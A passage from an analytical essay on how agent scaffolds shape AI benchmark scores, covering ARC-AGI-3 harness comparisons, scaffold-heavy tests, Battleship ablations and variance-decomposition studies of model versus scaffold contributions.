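GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3 even though it had solved a long-standing problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributes much of this to the official scaffold. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, though the model could still see its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also began to drop the oldest part.

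OpenAI made two changes. It kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and instead of dropping old material it used compaction, which summarises the conversation when it grows too long. The model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much. By OpenAI's estimate, the average human tester scored 48 per cent. OpenAI reported only the combined effect of the two changes. It also sells access to the settings it recommends.

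ARC Prize found an even larger effect when it tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on hidden games with two scaffolds. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, while with the Provider Adapter harness it kept its private reasoning and used compaction. The effort setting controls how much the model reasons.

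| Effort setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores are 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, but they come from different effort settings. At the high setting, the scaffold made a difference of 45 points, from 54.8 to 99.9 per cent. Small differences within a column mean little, because under ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* each score comes from a single run, not an average.

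The effort setting mattered a great deal with the Standard harness and hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. This suggests that much of the reasoning in the Standard runs was spent on working the game out again, although those runs alone could give the impression that Astra needs a lot of reasoning to learn a new game. The Provider Adapter's higher scores didn't come from more computation, since its runs cost less at every setting.

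ARC Prize now reports the two results separately because they measure different things. The Standard harness shows how models from different companies compare when they all have the same simple interface. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

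The second result is more informative about what Astra can do, because the preserved reasoning was the model's own and no outside program or person worked out the games. The Standard score shows that Astra often couldn't learn the games it failed from its notes alone, but not that it couldn't learn them at all. Knowing what to write down is a skill worth testing, but the people who set the human baseline could remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

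The benchmark only requires Astra to learn a game while playing it. If someone claimed that Astra would remember the games next week, it would be fair to call compaction a capability contortion, a workaround that hides a missing long-term memory.

### What different scaffolds supply

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, divide a scaffold's work into six jobs: presenting observations, choosing the context, running the loop, carrying out actions, storing the state of the task, and checking results. The rules of ARC-AGI-3 don't specify how most of these jobs are done. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) notes that a scaffold can show the board as a picture, a grid of symbols, a list of objects or a list of changes.

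The Duke team's later scaffold, PRO-LONG, mainly stores the state. It keeps a complete log of every move and board, which the model searches by writing code (Fox, Wang and colleagues, *PRO-LONG*, 2026). ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG. In a maze game with guards, the model wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrols. ARC Prize says we should credit such results to the model and its tools together. That's right, but Astra made these tools itself after working out the rules, whereas an engineer wrote the bakery's route solver.

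Other scaffolds appear on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where developers report their own scores on the public games. The table sorts several of them by what they add and by who works out the game.

| Scaffold | What it adds | Who works out the game |
|---|---|---|
| Human replay | Recorded winning moves | The people who played it |
| Standard harness | Notes that the model chooses to keep | The model |
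| Provider Adapter | The model's earlier reasoning, with summaries | The model |
| PRO-LONG | A full log, and tools for searching it and running code | The model, with programs it writes |
| Retrodict | A log, and a rule that each hypothesis must fit past moves | The model, using a check its designer chose |
| baseline1 | Instructions to write a simulator of the game and plan with it | The model, following its designer's strategy |

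The last two scaffolds are harder to classify than the others. Testing a hypothesis against the record before acting on it is part of good scientific practice, and in Retrodict a person supplied that idea. A model that succeeds with this help gets credit for finding the rules of the game, but its success is weak evidence that it would have checked its hypotheses without being made to.

We can't tell from the leaderboard scores which scaffold is best, because the entries may use different models and allow different numbers of moves. On the leaderboard, baseline1 scored 99.0 per cent, but in the comparison by Fox and colleagues it scored 45.1 per cent with GPT-5.5 and a limit of 500 moves per game.

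### Scaffolds that hardly need a model

In some tests, the scaffold makes nearly all the decisions. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) examined one of their own tests in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. The task was to download trade records from an unreliable data service, remove duplicates and totals, and submit the rest. Two leading models each scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

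The scaffold retried failed downloads, fetched every page, removed the duplicates and submitted the result, while the model only filled in a few blanks. The scoring checked only the format of the submission, so a set of invented records scored the same as the correct set.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the decisions back to the model and compared its submission with the true records. On a scale from 0 to 1, eight models' scores now ranged from 0 for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 7B to 0.974 for Claude Fable 5. Both changes were necessary. With the old scaffold, the models submitted identical records, so correct scoring alone couldn't distinguish them.

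They propose a condition for crediting a model with a test result. If D_claimed is the set of decisions that the test is supposed to measure, and D_model is the set that the scaffold leaves to the model, then

D_claimed ⊆ D_model.

The model must make all the decisions it gets credit for. If it doesn't, the tester can either let it make those decisions or attribute the score to the whole system. The Provider Adapter meets this condition for learning a game, but the human replay doesn't meet it at all.

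However, removing the scaffold also gave the models a new task, writing out the whole cleaned set of records, and a weak model may have scored 0 because it failed at the copying. A score without a scaffold can therefore underestimate a model's judgment, much as the explicit grammar questions underestimated models' knowledge of grammar.

### A Battleship player with and without a model

Jung and Son (2026), in *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, built a scaffold in four layers for a version of Battleship. The player has 40 shots to sink hidden ships on an 8-by-8 board, can ask up to 15 questions, and sometimes gets false information. The first layer estimates where the ships are and fires at the likeliest cell. The second plans by working out which shot or question would narrow down the possibilities most. The third checks for signs that the estimates are wrong and adjusts the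 strategy. Only the fourth uses a language model, a small one that may revise the strategy when confidence is low.

| System | Turns using a language model | Games won (of 54) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-nano alone | 100% | 29.6% | 19.1–42.8% |
| gpt-5-mini alone | 100% | 77.8% | 65.1–86.8% |
| Estimates only | 0% | 50.0% | 37.1–62.9% |
| Planning added | 0% | 74.1% | 61.1–83.9% |
| Third layer added but switched off | 0% | 57.4% | 44.2–69.7% |
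| Third layer switched on | 0% | 55.6% | 42.4–68.0% |
| Language model added | 4.3% | 53.7% | 40.6–66.3% |

Planning raised the win rate by 24 percentage points without help from a language model. The intervals before and after this step overlap from 61.1 to 62.9 per cent, although the paper says they don't. The gain is probably still real, because a direct comparison of 27 wins with 40 gives a p-value of about 0.01 if we treat the games as independent. But some of the gain may come from having more information, since the planner asked about 12 questions per game and the first layer asked none.

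The win rate fell as Jung and Son added the later layers. Most of the drop came when they installed the third layer, before they switched it on. Installing it also changed the rules for asking questions, and the average number of questions per game fell from 11.9 to 8.0. They therefore don't attribute that drop in the win rate to the layer itself.

Jung and Son conclude that the language model had only a small residual role. This is true of their scaffold, which they designed to leave the model little to do. But gpt-5-mini won about as often without a planner, so a language model can also do nearly all the work.

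This creates a problem for measuring a part's contribution by removing it. Suppose an engineer combined the planner with gpt-5-mini so that each could take over from the other, and the combination won 80 per cent of its games. It would win about 78 per cent without the planner and about 74 per cent without gpt-5-mini. Each part would therefore seem to contribute almost nothing, although the system would lose badly with both removed.

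### Dividing the credit by statistics

Researchers have also tried to divide the credit over many systems at once. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. He assumed that a system's ability is the sum of three parts,

ability = model + scaffold + pair,

where "pair" covers whatever is special about a particular combination. The difference between the system's ability and the difficulty of a task determines the odds that the system will solve the task. He then estimated how much of the variance in ability, the spread between systems, came from each part.

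Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *MedicalHarness*. They paired each of five open-weight models with each of five scaffolds and ran every combination three times on the same 107 medical tasks. The tasks included calculating risk scores, finding facts in long patient histories and dealing with insurance websites. The table shows both sets of results, with 95 per cent intervals for two of Bulut's analyses.

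| Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% | Included in pair |
| SWE-bench Verified, the 35 where models and scaffolds cross | 81% (54–93%) | 14% (2–39%) | 5% (2–14%) | Included in pair |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 143 runs | 88% (82–93%) | 8% (4–14%) | 4% (2–6%) | Included in pair |
| Medical tasks | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |

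The first row is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold. When a model and a scaffold have only ever run with each other, their results can't separate the model's effect from the scaffold's, so the split depends mostly on statistical assumptions. In the second row, every model ran in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold ran with at least two models. This comparison is fairer, but it includes only ten models and ten scaffolds, so the intervals are wide. The scaffold's effect in this group wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.11).

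Bulut warns that none of these effects is causal, because teams choose their models and scaffolds together. A team with a strong model might also have more money to spend on its scaffold. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing every model with every scaffold.

Their averages also hide large differences between tasks. For finding facts in patient histories, the scaffold accounted for 25 per cent of the variance, and its interaction with the model accounted for another 15 per cent. For long data-processing tasks, which the systems rarely completed, 40 per cent of the variance was variation between repeated runs.

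The scaffolds in the medical study had more effect on whether a model delivered an answer than on how good the answer was. For calculations and patient histories, the share of questions that a model answered at all varied by up to 54 percentage points between scaffolds. On questions that it answered with every scaffold, its scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points.

### A share of the variance isn't a share of the work

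Bulut's 81 per cent does not mean that the model contributes 81 per cent of the system's performance. To see why, suppose that a system's success rate is the quality of its model multiplied by the quality of its scaffold, and that a tester tries two models and two scaffolds.

| | Scaffold of quality 0.5 | Scaffold of quality 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Model of quality 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Model of quality 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

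The average of the four scores is 0.375. The two models average 0.15 and 0.60, so each is 0.225 away from that average. The two scaffolds average 0.25 and 0.50, so each is 0.125 away. If these effects added up, the weakest combination would score 0.375 − 0.225 − 0.125 = 0.025. It scores 0.10, and the difference of 0.075 is the interaction, which has the same size in all four combinations. The squares of 0.225, 0.125 and 0.075 are 0.0506, 0.0156 and 0.0056, so the model accounts for 70 per cent of the variance, the scaffold for 22 per cent and the interaction for 8 per cent.

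The next table uses the same two models and multiplication rule, and changes only the scaffolds the tester compares.

| Quality of the two scaffolds | Model's share | Scaffold's share | Pair's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1.0 | 70% | 22% | 8% |
| 0.9 and 1.0 | 99% | 1% | Under 1% |
| 0 and 1.0 | 21% | 58% | 21% |

In the second row, the model's share is 99 per cent because the scaffolds are almost equally good, but the success rate would be zero without a scaffold. The last row includes the case with no scaffold, and there the scaffold has the largest share. The work can't be divided between the model and the scaffold, just as the area of a field can't be divided between its length and its width. If many fields are almost equally wide, nearly all the differences in area come from length, even though a field with no width would have no area.

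The twelve GPT-6 Astra scores above are a real example of this. By the same method, the scaffold accounts for about 85 per cent of the variance, the effort setting for 8 and their interaction for 7. The model accounts for none, because there was only one. The scaffold explained very little of the variance for the agents that Ríos-García and colleagues tested, but their two scaffolds were very similar.

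The shares also depend on the scale used to measure performance. If the tester in the first example used the logarithm of the success rate, the effects of the model and scaffold would add instead of multiply. The model's share would then be 80 per cent, the scaffold's 20 and the pair's zero. Bulut measured ability in log-odds and Wang and colleagues used average scores, so pair shares of 5 per cent in one study and 12 per cent in the other don't necessarily conflict.

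A scaffold can explain little of the overall variance in test results and still have a very large effect on one model's result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analysed about 60,000 answers to safety tests. The scaffold alone explained less than 1 per cent of the variance, and its interaction with the choice of test explained 1.5 per cent. But for one DeepSeek model on one test of truthfulness, the scaffold changed the result by up to 47.5 percentage points. Anyone about to use that model would need to know this as well as the overall figures.

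### What each kind of comparison can establish

Removing part of a scaffold can show that a particular system depends on it. Wang and colleagues switched off one scaffold's parts one at a time. Without a tool for keeping a written plan, GPT-OSS-120B's success rate on browser tasks fell from 18 per cent to about zero, and it ended its attempts much sooner. Qwen3.6-35B did just as well without the tool. So a finding that one model depends on a planning tool may not apply to another model, even on the same tasks.

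The effect of removing a scaffold also depends on what remains. After every call to GPT-5.5, Fox and colleagues deleted the files the model had written. Without PRO-LONG's log, this lowered the model's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 24.0 to 19.9 per cent. With the log, the score barely changed (41.2 and 40.7 per cent), presumably because the model could find the same information there. Someone who had tested only the system with the log might have concluded that the model's files were useless.

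They also found that the log was of limited use on its own. A model that could only read and search it scored 27.2 per cent, and letting the model run Python as well raised the score to 38.3 per cent. The log supplied the facts, but the model still needed a way to calculate with them. As with the bakery's notes file, a tester also has to check what the removed part contained.

Replacing one part of a scaffold with a carefully chosen substitute can show why that part helps. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, gave models customer-service tasks, such as changing an order, and a plan written in advance for each one. In the comparison condition, they replaced the plan with an equal number of shuffled words from the company's policies. The real plans raised the success rate by 7.17 percentage points, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.15 to 13.36. The gain can't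 have come just from having more text, so it's reasonable to attribute it to what the plans said. As with the chess program, the model gets credit only for following the plan, not for devising it.

In the same study, a final checker rejected 61 per cent of the wrong results and 17 per cent of the correct ones. The checker ran only after the model had finished, so it couldn't have improved the model's problem-solving. But a tester who counted only accepted answers might mistake the checker's effect for an improvement in the model.

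Crossed designs, which test several models in several scaffolds, can show whether a scaffold that helps one model also helps another. In Bulut's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53 per cent, in an agent scaffold built by the company EPAM. GPT-4o scored only 26 per cent in the same scaffold, but 38 to 39 per cent in two others. Testing either model alone would have given a misleading impression of the EPAM scaffold.

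To separate these effects, the same models and scaffolds have to appear in more than one combination. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) makes a similar point about benchmarks. If a scaffold appears on only one, nobody can tell from the data whether it is good in general or just suits that benchmark. Each combination also has to be run more than once, because otherwise ordinary variation between runs looks like a special fit between a model and a scaffold.

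With enough overlap in a crossed design, researchers can predict how well untried combinations of model and scaffold will perform. Bulut's predictions of success rates on SWE-bench Verified were off by an average of 7.4 percentage points when his data included both the model and the scaffold, but never together, and by 11.2 points when the data included only one of them.
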